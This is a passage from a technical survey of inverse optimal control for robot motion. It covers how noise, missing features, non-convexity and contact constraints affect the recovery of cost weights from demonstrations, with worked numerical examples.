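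### Why smoothness features suffer most

Most costs for robot motion penalise acceleration or jerk, which have to be computed from differences between recorded positions. Acceleration is the second difference (xₜ − 2xₜ₋₁ + xₜ₋₂) divided by the square of the time step. If the positions have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 mm and the samples are 0.01 s apart, the error in the acceleration has a standard deviation of √6 · 0.001 / 0.0001, or about 24 m/s², which is roughly two and a half times the acceleration of gravity.

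Inverse KKT takes one more step, because it needs the gradient of the squared acceleration. Each position appears in three neighbouring accelerations, and adding up their contributions gives a fourth difference:

```
2 (xₜ₊₂ − 4xₜ₊₁ + 6xₜ − 4xₜ₋₁ + xₜ₋₂) / (time step)⁴
```

To see how much of this gradient is noise, take a hand that moves 0.3 m in one second along the path that minimises jerk. The table compares the largest gradient on the clean path with the noise that 1 mm errors add, in metres and seconds:

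| Squared feature | Largest clean gradient | Standard deviation of noise | Noise relative to gradient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distance to the target | 0.6 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| Velocity | 3.5 | 49 | 14 |
| Acceleration | 216 | 1,670,000 | 7,700 |

The weight on squared acceleration multiplies a term that is almost pure noise, so making that weight very small is the easiest way to reduce the loss. Minimising the recovered cost can then produce abrupt movements even if the teacher moved smoothly.

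A faster camera makes this worse. If it samples every 0.005 s with the same 1 mm errors, the noise in the acceleration quadruples and the noise in the gradient of the squared acceleration grows sixteenfold. The calculation assumes errors at neighbouring samples are independent. A slowly changing error, such as one caused by a marker sliding on the skin, mostly cancels in the finite differences.

Bečanović and colleagues use five features for their two-joint arm, and two of them, joint jerk and the rate of change of torque, involve a third derivative of the joint angles. With samples every 0.01 s, errors of 0.1° in a joint angle become errors of about 7,800 rad/s³ in the jerk. Their single-level method still tolerated much larger angle errors, because it fits the trajectory by comparing recorded angles with planned ones, without differentiating the recording.

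### Simulations with added noise

Englert and colleagues measured how much noise inverse KKT can tolerate. They added normally distributed noise, at levels between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻³, to optimal demonstrations of the same simulated seven-joint arm moving its hand to a target. At each level, they averaged the error in the weights over 100 random seeds. They counted the task as successful if the hand came within 1 cm of the target under the recovered cost. The error grew steadily with the noise, and the task failed once the standard deviation exceeded 2 × 10⁻⁵.

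Inverse KKT gives no unit for the noise. If it is in radians, an error of this size in one joint moves the hand of a one-metre arm by 0.02 mm, which is 500 times smaller than the tolerance. Sensor rounding alone could exceed this noise, because a sensor that divides a full turn into 65,536 steps has rounding errors with a standard deviation of about 2.8 × 10⁻⁵ radians.

Englert and colleagues conclude that inverse KKT requires optimal demonstrations. This is strong evidence because they developed the method. But they did not repeat the test with increasing numbers of demonstrations, so the result does not show how much of the error was bias. They also did not run another method on the same noisy data, so it isn't clear how much better trajectory fitting would have done with so few demonstrations.

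Colombel, Daney and Charpillet describe a way to judge whether a result can be trusted in *On the Reliability of Inverse Optimal Control* (2022). They apply singular value decomposition to the matrix of gradients that multiplies the weights and multipliers in the stationarity equations. If the recording is clean and determines the weights, the matrix sends exactly one direction to zero, and that direction contains the weights. The singular values measure how strongly the matrix stretches each of the other directions.

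A disturbance rotates the recovered direction by at most roughly the size of the disturbance divided by the smallest non-zero singular value. For the rail, this singular value is 1.37, so a disturbance of 0.1 rotates the recovered direction by at most about 4 degrees. When two features favour nearly the same motions, the singular value can be close to zero, so a tiny disturbance can completely change the recovered mixture of the two.

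Colombel and colleagues compared the recovered weights with known weights at several noise levels and for several models. Bečanović and colleagues cite the study's results for a two-joint planar arm as evidence against inverse KKT, while Colombel and colleagues present the singular value decomposition as a way to make the results reliable. The two readings are compatible, because a user can detect unreliable weights from the singular values even if the singular values cannot be used to correct them.

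### A proof of inconsistency

Aswani, Shen and Siddiq (2015), in *Inverse Optimization with Noisy Data*, proved that minimising the KKT residual is statistically inconsistent. The result concerns the version of Keshavarz and colleagues, which penalises violations of stationarity and of complementary slackness. It assumes that the forward problem is convex, that the set of allowed parameters is convex, and that the true parameters are identifiable. Here, identifiability has three parts:

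- Each recording is an optimal decision plus an error that has mean zero and finite variance and does not depend on the circumstances or the decision.
- Any wrong parameters would predict a different decision in some circumstances that actually occur.
- The optimal decision is unique, except in circumstances that have probability zero.

These are favourable conditions, and the method can still converge to the wrong answer. The proof is a counterexample, so it does not show that the method fails in every problem that meets the conditions. Someone chooses a number x to

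```
minimise    x² − (θ + u) x
subject to  0 ≤ x ≤ 10
```

The circumstance u is 0 or 20 with equal probability, and the unknown parameter θ is 10. When u is 0, the best choice is 5. When u is 20, the best choice would be 15, but the upper limit is 10, so the person chooses 10. Each recording is too high or too low by 1, so the recorded values are 4, 6, 9 and 11.

The recordings near the limit cause the bias. At 9, the slope of the cost is −(θ + 2), so the limit's multiplier would have to equal θ + 2 to balance it. But the recording is 1 short of the limit, so any multiplier violates complementary slackness by its own size. The best compromise is a multiplier that balances half of the slope, which leaves a penalty of ½(θ + 2)². By the same reasoning, the penalty at 11 is ½(θ − 2)². The sum of these penalties shrinks as θ falls towards zero, because a smaller θ means the person was pressing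 less hard against the limit. As the data grow, the estimate tends to about 6.59.

The recordings at 4 and 6 alone would give exactly 10. Trajectory fitting automatically relies on them, because every allowed θ predicts a stop at 10 when u is 20, so the recordings at u = 20 cannot affect the fit. The proof does not cover the version of inverse KKT that Englert and colleagues use, but that version does no better on this example. It sets the multiplier to zero when the recording falls short of the limit, and if it treats the limit as active at 11, its estimate tends to 6.

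This bias comes entirely from the inequality constraint, since the slope is 2x − θ − u and θ multiplies nothing noisy. The bias in the rail example arose because the unknown weights multiplied the errors. Problems with contacts and smoothness costs can have both biases.

Aswani and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to measuring the wrong error. The residual measures how suboptimal a recorded decision is, while the noise shifts the decision itself. Another convex method, which penalises violations of a different optimality condition, is also inconsistent, but its estimate on the same four values tends to 9.84, which is only slightly wrong.

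In simulations, they compared the residual method with a consistent form of trajectory fitting that tries the possible parameter values on a fine grid. In the linear problem, the optimal decision always lies at a limit. In the quadratic problem, it often lies between the limits. The noise had a standard deviation of 1, and the table shows the error in the single parameter, averaged over 100 repetitions:

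| Problem | Method | 10 decisions | 100 decisions | 1,000 decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | KKT residual | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Linear | Trajectory fitting | 0.26 | 0.02 | 0.0009 |
| Quadratic | KKT residual | 0.51 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Quadratic | Trajectory fitting | 0.46 | 0.05 | 0.006 |

The residual method barely improved with the additional data on the linear problem. On the quadratic problem, it was nearly as good as trajectory fitting up to 100 decisions.

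They also fitted a model that weighs comfort against energy use to real thermostat settings from a university building in Berkeley. With 1,000 training points, the mean squared prediction error was 2.22 for the residual method and 1.31 for trajectory fitting, or typical errors of about 1.5 and 1.1 degrees Fahrenheit. The residual method's mean squared error was almost the same, 2.24, with only ten points. No one knows the occupants' true preferences, but this result shows that the residual method can also predict worse than trajectory fitting when the errors come from real people.

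### Small noise and few demonstrations

Rickenbach and colleagues (2025) accept that the least-squares version of inverse KKT is generally biased. They use it anyway because, according to earlier studies, it approximates the weights well when the noise is sufficiently small, though they do not say how small the noise must be.

The rail example supports part of this defence. For small σ, the bias in w₁ is about σ²/8, while the scatter of an estimate from a single demonstration is about 0.4σ. Halving the noise therefore halves the scatter but divides the bias by four. With N demonstrations the scatter falls to about 0.4σ/√N, so it takes about 1,000 demonstrations for the scatter to become as small as the bias when σ = 0.1, and about 40 when σ = 0.5.

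In the same example, trajectory fitting has a scatter of about 0.35σ/√N. With five demonstrations, the methods would therefore differ little, even though only trajectory fitting is consistent. Aswani and colleagues also found little difference in their simulations of the quadratic problem, where the average error with 30 decisions was 0.23 for the residual method and 0.25 for trajectory fitting.

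The defence is much weaker for smoothness features, because the noise that matters there is in the gradients, and differencing four times makes even a millimetre of position error enormous. The failure at 2 × 10⁻⁵ in the test by Englert and colleagues suggests that the range of sufficiently small noise can be very narrow for an arm. Consistency is therefore a poor guide for choosing a method when there are only a handful of demonstrations. It is better to add realistic noise to a planned motion and check whether the method still recovers the weights.

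### Smoothing the recordings first

Since differentiation causes much of the problem, one can smooth the recording before taking derivatives. The simplest filter replaces each position with the average of its neighbours. For the 1 mm errors above, averaging over n samples reduces the noise in the acceleration to about 20/n m/s². With 12 samples this is 1.7 m/s², about as large as the peak acceleration of the reach. Reducing it to a tenth of that peak would require a window of about 1.2 seconds, longer than the whole movement. Better filters remove more noise for the same blurring, but removing more noise still blurs the movement more.

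Smoothing also changes the motion. The 12-sample average shifts the path of the reach by up to about 1 mm, as much as the original noise, and always in the same direction. If a hand moves steadily until it hits a wall, the smoothed recording shows it slowing down 0.06 s before contact. The weights recovered from that recording could wrongly imply that the teacher was being cautious. A strong filter can also make a teacher's jerky motion look smooth and so increase the recovered weight on smoothness.

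Aswani and colleagues smooth across decisions instead of across time. Their second estimator replaces each recorded decision with a weighted average of decisions made in similar circumstances, and chooses the parameters that make these averages as close to optimal as possible. Choosing the parameters is a convex problem, as in inverse KKT. They prove that the estimator is consistent if, among other conditions, the objective is strictly convex and linear in the unknown parameters and the constraints are known. On a problem with 100 unknown parameters and 1,000 noisy decisions, its error was 2.7, compared with 17.8 for the residual method.

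The theoretical guarantee requires a lot of data. The bound on the largest error left after smoothing shrinks as n^(−1/(18m)), where n is the number of decisions and m is the number of quantities that describe the circumstances. Even with m = 1, halving the bound takes about 262,000 times as many decisions. Actual errors may fall much faster than this bound, but someone teaching a robot with a door in varying positions and angles would still need many demonstrations at similar positions and angles.

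### Habits and hesitation

The calculations so far assume errors that average to zero, but people also make the same mistake repeatedly. Suppose the demonstrator on the rail habitually stops 0.1 early in x₁, at (1.4, 0.6), although her true weights are still 0.75 and 0.25. Inverse KKT recovers weights of 0.7 and 0.3 with zero residual, and trajectory fitting recovers the same weights with zero distance. The maximum-entropy model gives the same ratio and, if she repeats the habit precisely, a large overall scale, as if she cared a great deal about stopping there.

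Averaging over more demonstrations does not remove this error under any of the three approaches. It shrinks the scatter around the wrong value, which makes the result look misleadingly certain. Corrections for measurement noise don't help either. The method of Wang and colleagues, for example, assumes that the demonstrator acts optimally and that all errors come from a sensor whose noise is independent of her actions.

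Aswani and colleagues count bounded rationality, people's departures from optimal decisions, as a source of noise, but their proof that the estimates converge to the true parameters requires errors with mean zero, which rules out habits. When the model is wrong, they have a weaker guarantee called risk consistency, under which the predictions of their form of trajectory fitting become as accurate as the chosen model allows, given suitable conditions. A robot can therefore learn to reproduce a habit as closely as its features permit, in scenes like those in the training data. That may be all a user wants, but the weights may still misrepresent what the teacher was trying to do.

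Hesitation is harder to average than a fixed offset because it occurs at different times. Suppose a teacher moves her hand one metre in one second, at constant speed except for a 0.2 s pause at a random moment. The average of many such recordings shows no pause. The hand starts at 1.25 m/s, slows to about 0.94 m/s for most of the movement and speeds up again at the end. An inverse method applied to this average would fit a cost to a movement she never made.

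A demonstration can be locally optimal even if the teacher reaches around the wrong side of a post, but habits and pauses make it suboptimal even locally, because a small change would have improved the motion.

Varying the scene can reveal a consistent error that repeated demonstrations in one scene would hide. Suppose the rail moves to x₁ + x₂ = 3, where the optimum under the true weights is at x₁ = 1.75. If the demonstrator again stops 0.1 early, the recovered weights are 0.65 and 0.35, rather than the 0.7 and 0.3 recovered from the first rail. No single set of weights fits both scenes exactly, so the residual and the fitting error are no longer zero. However, a feature missing from the cost could produce the same pattern, so we can't tell the cause from the disagreement alone.

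## When the demonstrations determine the cost

A zero residual does not identify the cost the demonstrator was minimising, even if the recording is flawless and the features are right. Quite different weights may also give a zero residual, and the demonstration may be a maximum of the recovered cost instead of a minimum.

### Stationary points that are not minima

In convex problems, a zero residual proves global optimality. Bečanović, Miller and colleagues (2022) list the conditions in *Assessing the Quality of a Set of Basis Functions*: convex cost terms with non-negative weights, linear equality constraints, convex inequality constraints, and at least one point that satisfies every inequality strictly. To check whether any weights make a demonstration exactly optimal, they only need to solve a linear program.

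Without convexity, satisfying the KKT conditions proves only that a demonstration is stationary, not that it minimises the cost. Suppose an arm one metre long turns about its shoulder, and x is its angle above the horizontal. The hand is then sin x metres above the shoulder, and the cost w sin²x penalises any difference in height between them. The derivative of this cost is w sin 2x. It is zero for every w at x = π/2, where the arm points straight up, so a demonstration of that position satisfies the conditions whatever the weight. But the cost is highest there, and its minima are at 0 and π, where the arm is horizontal.

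Inverse KKT can even select weights that make the demonstration such a maximum instead of the true weights. For example, with x − 1.6 as an added feature, a demonstrator who cares only about reaching an angle of 1.6 might stop at π/2, which is 0.029 short. The loss is then (2 · 0.029 · w₂)², where w₂ is the weight on the added feature. If the weights sum to 1, minimising this loss sets w₂ to 0 and puts all the weight on height. A robot that minimises the recovered cost then lowers its arm to the horizontal.

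A second-order check catches this error. It uses the curvature of the Lagrangian in the directions that the active constraints leave free:

```
M = Σᵢ wᵢ ∇²(φᵢ²) + Σⱼ λⱼ ∇²gⱼ + Σₖ νₖ ∇²hₖ

compute the eigenvalues of  NᵀMN
```

The columns of N span the free directions. If all the eigenvalues are positive and every active inequality has a positive multiplier, the demonstration is a local minimum. A negative eigenvalue means some small allowed movement lowers the cost, so the weights are wrong. If the smallest eigenvalue is zero, the check is inconclusive. For the upright arm with all the weight on height, N is 1 and M is −2w, so the weights fail the check.

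*Gradient based Bilevel for Inverse Optimal Control, a Riemannian approach* (Dahmani, Bonnet and colleagues, 2026) computes the same matrix NᵀMN for a different purpose and requires only that it have full rank. The upright arm meets that requirement because −2w is not zero. Detecting a maximum requires checking the signs of the matrix's eigenvalues.

The check could also be added to inverse KKT as a constraint that NᵀMN have no negative eigenvalues. The problem stays convex because M is linear in the weights and multipliers and N depends only on the demonstration, but it becomes a semidefinite program instead of a quadratic one. In the arm example, the constraint forces w₂ to be at least 0.5, and the solver returns equal weights. The cost is then so flat around the demonstration that its minimum lies 20 degrees further on, so a planning run with the recovered weights is still needed.

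Passing the check proves only local optimality. Pauwels, Henrion and Lasserre (2014), in *Inverse optimal control with polynomial optimization*, use a stronger condition, the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman condition. For a system ẋ = f(x, u) whose cost accumulates at the rate ℓ(x, u), it requires a function v of the state with

```
ℓ(x, u) + ∇v(x)ᵀ f(x, u) ≥ 0    for all allowed x and u
                         = 0    along the demonstration
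```

Adding this up over time shows that every motion has a cost of at least v(start) − v(end), and that the demonstration's cost is exactly this amount, so no other motion between the same end points can have a lower cost. Pauwels and colleagues solve the inverse problem numerically with polynomial optimisation, which becomes computationally demanding for robots. A polynomial of degree four in the 14 joint positions and velocities of a seven-joint arm already has 3,060 coefficients.

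### The null space of the stationarity equations

Whether other weights fit equally well is a question about linear equations. At a fixed demonstration, stationarity reads

```
K z = 0,    K = [ B  J̃ᵀ ],    z = (w, λ, ν)
```

where the columns of B are the gradients of the squared features, those of J̃ᵀ are the gradients of the active constraints, and z lists the weights followed by the multipliers. The null space of K is the set of all solutions z. With perfect data, it contains the true weights and multipliers and all their multiples, so it has at least one dimension.

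If the null space has exactly one dimension, every solution is a multiple of the true one, and the weights are identifiable. If it has two, there is a solution z′ that points in another direction. Adding a small amount of z′ to the true solution gives another solution, which also satisfies the sign conditions if the true weights and the multipliers of the active inequalities are all positive. Its weights differ from the true ones because, under the constraint qualification, each set of weights has only one set of multipliers. When a true weight is zero, the sign conditions sometimes leave a single answer even though the null space has more than one dimension.

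For the point on the rail x₁ + x₂ = 2 with two cost terms, K has two rows and three columns:

```
K = [ −1   0   1 ]
    [  0  −3   1 ]
```

Its null space consists of the multiples of (0.75, 0.25, 0.75), which are the two weights and the rail's multiplier.

Each extra unknown adds a column to K and makes a large null space more likely. For example, a seven-joint arm with an upper and a lower limit on each joint has 700 joint-limit multipliers over 50 time steps, but only 350 stationarity equations. Rickenbach and colleagues note that complementary slackness often resolves this by removing the multipliers of all inactive inequalities.

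Even with enough equations, the demonstrations may not determine the cost, because the equations may contain no information about it. If a system stays at an equilibrium, as when an arm rests on its target, recording it for longer does not help because, as *Inverse Optimal Control from Incomplete Trajectory Observations* points out, the recording satisfies the optimality conditions but is uninformative about the cost.

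### A third cost term on the rail

Suppose the demonstrator on the rail also prefers to keep x₁ small. The cost becomes

```
w₁(x₁ − 2)² + w₂(x₂ − 2)² + w₃x₁²
```

She again stops at (1.5, 0.5), where the gradient of the cost is (−w₁ + 3w₃, −3w₂). The rail pushes equally on both coordinates, so the two entries must be equal, which gives w₁ = 3(w₂ + w₃). If the weights sum to 1, then w₁ = 0.75 and w₂ + w₃ = 0.25. Nothing determines how the 0.25 is divided between w₂ and w₃.

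This is because x₂ − 2 = −x₁ everywhere on this rail, so (x₂ − 2)² and x₁² are the same function there. Repeating the demonstration would not separate them. The null space has two dimensions, so w₂ = 0.1 is only one of infinitely many equally good answers a solver could return. Reporting the range of each weight is more informative. Two linear programs can find this range by minimising and maximising the weight subject to stationarity. Here w₂ can be anything from 0 to 0.25.

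Moving the rail to x₁ + x₂ = 3 separates the terms. The demonstrator now stops at (1.65, 1.35), where stationarity requires

```
0.7w₁ = 1.3w₂ + 3.3w₃
```

Together with the first demonstration, this gives w₂ = 0.15 and w₃ = 0.10. In general, on the rail x₁ + x₂ = s, the optimum is at x₁ = 1.5 + w₂(s − 2) for all weights that fit the first demonstration:

| Weights (w₁, w₂, w₃) | x₁ on the rail s = 2 | s = 3 | s = 4 |
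| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.75, 0.25, 0 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 2.0 |
| 0.75, 0.15, 0.10 | 1.5 | 1.65 | 1.8 |
| 0.75, 0, 0.25 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

A robot that works only on the rail s = 2 can use any of these costs. On the other rails the costs produce different motions, and an engineer who had tested the robot only on s = 2 would not have seen this.

### Correlated features

The two terms coincide exactly on one rail, but similar features make the weights nearly as hard to recover. A second demonstration on the rail s = 2.1 would also reduce the null space to one dimension. But the optimum there is at x₁ = 1.5 + 0.1w₂, so an error of 0.01 in the recorded position changes the recovered w₂ by 0.1, two thirds of its true value. On the rail s = 3, the same error changes it by only 0.01.

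Dahmani and colleagues give a formula for how far the optimal trajectory moves when the weights change slightly. In the notation used here, it is

```
dx = −N (NᵀMN)⁻¹ NᵀB dw
```

where dw is a change that keeps the sum of the weights fixed. For dw = (0, −1, 1), which shifts weight from the second term to the third, dx is zero on the first rail. On the rail s = 3, x₁ falls at a rate of 1. According to *Inverse Optimal Control with Convex Features and Box Constraints* (2026), the weights are locally identifiable if no such change leaves the optimal trajectory in place to first order. "Locally" means that no other weights nearby give the same trajectory.

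In convex problems, if no nearby weights make the same trajectory optimal, no distant ones do either. This is because if two sets of weights make a trajectory optimal, every mixture of them does too, so a distant alternative would imply others close by.

The sensitivity formula also shows which features to merge or drop. If changing the weights in some direction moves the trajectory by less than the measurement error, the recordings cannot determine the weights in that direction. Dahmani and colleagues suggest using this to find a smaller set of features automatically, but leave it for future work. In the Bečanović study of a two-joint arm, the recovered trajectory was sometimes accurate although the weights were not, and this test might have shown which weights to distrust. How strongly features are correlated also depends on the motion. Penalising joint velocity and penalising joint jerk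 may produce almost the same reach but different motions around a sharp corner, so more varied demonstrations can separate features that a single reach cannot.

### Recovering weights from part of a trajectory

Cameras often miss part of a motion, for example when someone walks in front of them. In *Inverse Optimal Control with Incomplete Observations* (2018), an earlier version of *Inverse Optimal Control from Incomplete Trajectory Observations*, Jin, Kulić and colleagues work out when a fragment is long enough to determine the weights.

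They use unsquared features φ and a system with n states and m inputs. Each step's equation of motion then has n multipliers, and stationarity links those of neighbouring steps:

```
λₜ = (∂f/∂xₜ)ᵀ λₜ₊₁ + (∂φ/∂xₜ)ᵀ w
0  = (∂f/∂uₜ)ᵀ λₜ   + (∂φ/∂uₜ)ᵀ w
```

Working backwards from the end of the fragment, the equation for λₜ expresses every multiplier inside it in terms of the weights and one vector λ_next, the multipliers of the step just after the recording stops. Substituting these expressions into the equation for the inputs leaves

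```
R · (w, λ_next) = 0
```

The recovery matrix R has k + n columns for k features, and each recorded step adds m rows without adding unknowns. The vector λ_next accounts for what the demonstrator was preparing to do next. For example, someone lifting a cup may already be leaning towards the shelf where she will put it. Without λ_next, the lifting alone would have to explain the lean.

The rank of R shows whether the fragment is sufficient:

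| Rank of R | Meaning with exact data |
| --- | --- |
| Less than k + n − 1 | Several sets of weights fit |
| k + n − 1 | One set of weights fits, up to scale, and irrelevant features have weight zero |
| k + n | No weights fit, so the cost contains something that the features lack |

Jin and colleagues prove that further observations cannot lower the rank if the Jacobian of the dynamics with respect to the state is invertible at the new step. A low rank can therefore mean that the fragment is too short. It can also mean that two different combinations of features explain the whole motion, in which case recording more of that motion does not help. A longer list of candidate features is more likely to include the true ones, but it is also more likely to allow a second explanation.

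In noisy data, R nearly always has rank k + n, so Jin and colleagues compare its two smallest singular values instead. If the smallest is close to zero and the next is much larger, some weights nearly fit and no independent alternative fits nearly as well. Their algorithm lengthens the fragment one step at a time until the ratio of the second-smallest value to the smallest reaches a threshold, such as 100.

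One comparison of the recovery matrix with KKT-based methods used the linear test system mentioned earlier, which has two states, one input, three weights and 100 time steps. The KKT-based methods needed about 25 observations to find the correct weights when the fragment began at step 1, and about 60 when it began at step 3. For later starts, they converged to wrong weights until the fragment reached the end of the motion. The recovery matrix found the correct weights after about 20 observations wherever the fragment began. Counting equations gives a minimum of four observations, so such counts can greatly underestimate the number needed.

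The comparison is somewhat unfair to inverse KKT, a method designed for complete recordings. Given a fragment, it effectively treats the last recorded step as the end of the motion. One of the wrong weights was also negative, which the version by Englert and colleagues does not allow. Adding λ_next to the unknowns of inverse KKT would remove the main cause of the failure and keep the problem convex.

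Jin and colleagues also simulated a 2,000-step motion of a two-link arm, with a cost of 0.6 times one squared torque plus 0.4 times the other. With noise of standard deviation 10⁻⁵, the algorithm used fragments of 65 steps on average, and with noise of 10⁻³ it used 289. The error in the weights stayed between 0.1 and 0.2 per cent because the longer fragments averaged out more of the noise. At a noise level of 10⁻⁴, adding four irrelevant features (the third and fourth powers of the torques) increased the average fragment from 101 to 414 steps and the error from 0.17 to 0.32 per cent. These are good results, but the true cost contained only two terms, so the algorithm had one ratio to find, and the added features were not close substitutes for the true ones.

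### Costs that change during the motion

The rank test assumes that the weights are constant throughout the fragment. In a jump, a person might minimise effort while crouching, then push off as hard as possible, then try to land softly. Bečanović and colleagues note that people's objectives may change in this way, and cite two studies that allow for it. *Inverse optimal control for multiphase cost functions* (Jin and colleagues, 2019) covers motions with several phases, and Westermann, Lin and Kulić (2020) analysed human jumping with time-varying objectives.

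Allowing the weights to change over time makes them harder to identify. If they can differ at every time step, each step adds k unknowns but only m equations. With two inputs and five features, the null space grows by at least three dimensions per step. Identifying the weights then requires a further assumption, such as that they change smoothly or that the motion consists of a few phases with constant weights.

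The fit also becomes harder to interpret. Two explanations fit the demonstrations on the rails s = 2 and s = 3 with zero residual. One uses three cost terms with constant weights. The other uses only the first two terms, with the demonstrator's weights changing from (0.75, 0.25) to (0.65, 0.35) between the demonstrations. A third demonstration, back on the rail s = 2, could help distinguish them. If she stopped at 1.5 again, the two-term explanation would require her weights to have changed and then changed back, which is less plausible than a third term.

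*Dynamic Inverse Optimization under Drift and Shocks* (2025) argues against treating repeated decisions under capacity limits as independent static problems. It concludes that solving the KKT equations separately for each period remains problematic even where the parameters are locally identifiable. This is a reason to estimate all periods together and penalise large changes between them, although the penalty can hide a real sudden change.

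### When the true cost is missing from the features

If the features omit a term in the cost, the other weights absorb it. Fitting only the first two terms to the stop at (1.5, 0.5) gives weights of 0.75 and 0.25 with zero residual, but the weight on x₂ is too large because it includes the 0.10 that belongs to the missing term. On this rail, two terms with non-negative weights can fit any stop between x₁ = 0 and x₁ = 2, so a single demonstration there cannot reveal a missing feature.

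Fitting both rails reveals the omission. The best weights are 0.73 and 0.27, which predict stops at x₁ = 1.46 and 1.73 instead of the recorded 1.5 and 1.65. If the recordings are accurate to 0.01, measurement error cannot explain differences of 0.04 and 0.08. The fit is much harder to judge from the inverse KKT loss, which is 0.016 at these weights.

Bečanović, Miller and colleagues therefore measure the distance from the demonstration to the nearest trajectory that is optimal under any allowed weights. A large distance means that the set of features is inadequate. Computing this distance exactly is a non-convex problem, the same one that trajectory fitting tries to solve, but for quadratic costs with linear constraints they can bound the distance from both sides. Any optimal trajectory that a local search finds gives an upper bound. A semidefinite relaxation, which replaces products of weights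 and positions with new variables and keeps only convex conditions on them, gives a lower bound. If a local search ends five degrees from the recording, the features may be inadequate or the search may have stopped too early. If the lower bound is also close to five degrees, no optimal trajectory is much closer, so the search did not stop too early.

### Projecting onto the set of optimal trajectories

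The projection method of Colombel, Daney and Charpillet (2023) uses the same geometry, but replaces the weights in the search with a determinant condition on the trajectory. They call the set of trajectories that are stationary for some weights a singularity curve. Dahmani and colleagues explain that each inverse method in effect moves a recording onto this curve in a different way. The methods agree if the recording is already on the curve. Otherwise they give different trajectories, and only orthogonal projection gives the nearest one.

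Consider a point that moves freely in the plane and has two targets, at (0, 0) and (2, 0). The cost is the sum of the squared distances to them, with weights w₁ and w₂. The gradients of the two terms form the matrix

```
K = 2 [ x₁   x₁ − 2 ]        det K = 8x₂
      [ x₂   x₂     ]
```

The determinant is zero on the line x₂ = 0, which is therefore the singularity curve. A recording at (1.5, 0.3) projects to (1.5, 0), which is optimal under weights of 0.25 and 0.75. A recording at (2.5, 0.3) projects to (2.5, 0), which is on the line but beyond both targets. Its weights are −0.25 and 1.25, as if the demonstrator were avoiding the target at (0, 0). *Projected Inverse Optimal Control* (Colombel, 2023) accordingly treats singularity, identifiability and feasibility as separate conditions, and leaves the choice of features as an open problem.

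When K is not square, the method uses the determinant of KᵀK, which is never negative. In this example it is 64x₂². Its gradient, 128x₂, is zero everywhere on the line x₂ = 0, so once a gradient-based solver gets close to the curve, it has no direction in which to correct a constraint violation. Dahmani and colleagues show that this happens in general and that it breaks the constraint qualification these solvers rely on.

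Their own method stays on the set by planning an optimal trajectory for each set of weights, and uses the sensitivity formula to update the weights. This is in effect bilevel trajectory fitting with gradients from implicit differentiation, the option Bečanović and colleagues had left untested. On five recorded pointing movements by one person, it took 26.7 seconds on average, compared with 100.2 seconds for an ordinary bilevel search. Both had a typical joint-angle error of about four degrees.

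On one of the five movements, the error was 8.7 degrees for the new method and 19.9 degrees for the ordinary search. Dahmani and colleagues suspect that the features caused these errors, rather than the solvers. But both methods used the same features, and the new method found weights with an error of only 8.7 degrees, so the features can explain at most that much. The other 11.2 degrees of the ordinary search's error came from the search itself.

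### Reproducing a motion or learning what someone wants

Some costs can't be told apart, however many demonstrations of a task one collects. *Linear conic optimization for inverse optimal control* (2014) notes that the inverse problem has many valid solutions, and that getting a unique one requires strong prior assumptions, which are sometimes arguably too restrictive. In one of its examples, a point in a disc of radius 1 has to reach the rim, and the control is the point's velocity u. The optimal velocity is u = x, where x is the point's position relative to the centre, so the point moves straight outwards and speeds up as it nears the rim.

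At least two costs produce this behaviour. One accumulates at the rate |x|² + |u|² and penalises distance from the centre and speed. The other accumulates at the rate |u − x|² and penalises any departure from the rule u = x. The first rate exceeds the second by 2xᵀu, which is the rate of change of |x|². Between a starting point x₀ and the rim, this difference adds up to 1 − |x₀|², whatever path the point takes. The two costs therefore rank all motions from the same start in the same order, and we cannot use demonstrations of this task to determine which cost produced them.

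The costs |x|² + |u|² and |u − x|² produce different motions when the task changes. If the point moves for a fixed time and no longer has to reach the rim, it moves towards the centre under the first cost but still moves outwards under the second.

*Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse LQR with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) shows that linear systems with quadratic costs have the same ambiguity whenever there are fewer inputs than states, as in most models of moving bodies. Take a cart with position p and velocity v, pushed by a single force. Adding 2pv to the running cost and subtracting p² from the final cost lowers the total cost by the starting value of p², which the force cannot affect. Both costs therefore give the same optimal force from any starting state. Restricting the form of the cost, for instance by leaving products such as pv out of the features, removes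 this ambiguity, but it assumes something about the demonstrator that the recordings don't show.

Different weights may produce the same motion in the recorded scenes and different motions elsewhere. Reproducing a person's behaviour and learning what she wants are separate aims and need separate tests. To test reproduction, one can set some demonstrations aside, plan motions for those scenes with the recovered cost, and measure how far the planned motions are from the person's. The held-out scenes should resemble those in which the robot will work, and if they do, the weights need not be unique for this purpose.

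A small error on held-out scenes is much weaker evidence about what the person wants, because every cost in the null space may pass the same test. To tell them apart, one has to find the costs that still fit and a situation in which they predict different motions. On the rails, the predictions spread out in proportion to s − 2, so a demonstration on the rail s = 4 separates the candidates twice as well as one on s = 3. In the disc, another run to the rim from a new starting point would not help. One would have to drop the requirement to reach the rim and see which way the demonstrator moves.

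## Contacts, limits and unknown constraints

Constraints shape a motion as much as costs do, especially in manipulation. In the disc example, removing the requirement to reach the rim changed the direction the point moved under one of the two costs.

### Contact as a constraint

Suppose the point on the line has weights of 0.25 and 0.75, so its cost is lowest at 0.75, but it has to touch a handle at 0.6. If contact is another cost term, W(x − 0.6)², the point stops 0.15/(1 + W) away from the handle. A weight of 149 leaves a gap of 0.001, and no finite weight reduces it to zero. The gap also depends on the other cost terms, so a weight that works in one scene may be too small in the next. With the equality constraint x − 0.6 = 0, the gap is zero in every scene, and the multiplier takes whatever value balances the gradient of the other terms.

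Englert and colleagues tested Levine and Koltun's method on a task in which a point had to touch a line and slide one unit down it. The method treated the contact as a cost term and missed the line by about 0.001 on the test motions. It also missed by 0.0006 on the training motions, so poor generalisation can't account for all of the error.

A gap of that size may be harmless. Over a 10 cm slide, the point would miss the line by about 0.1 mm, which a soft fingertip could absorb. But nothing keeps the gap small in a new scene, which is a stronger objection than its size here.

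This is the best argument for KKT-based methods in manipulation, but it doesn't favor them over every alternative. Exact contact comes from the constraint in the forward problem, so a bilevel search also achieves it if its planner enforces the constraint. The particular advantage of inverse KKT is that including contacts adds little computation, because the projection eliminates their multipliers before the search for weights begins.

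The projection also discards evidence, so we cannot tell from a hand resting on a table how much further down the teacher would have liked to move it.

### Choosing the equality constraints

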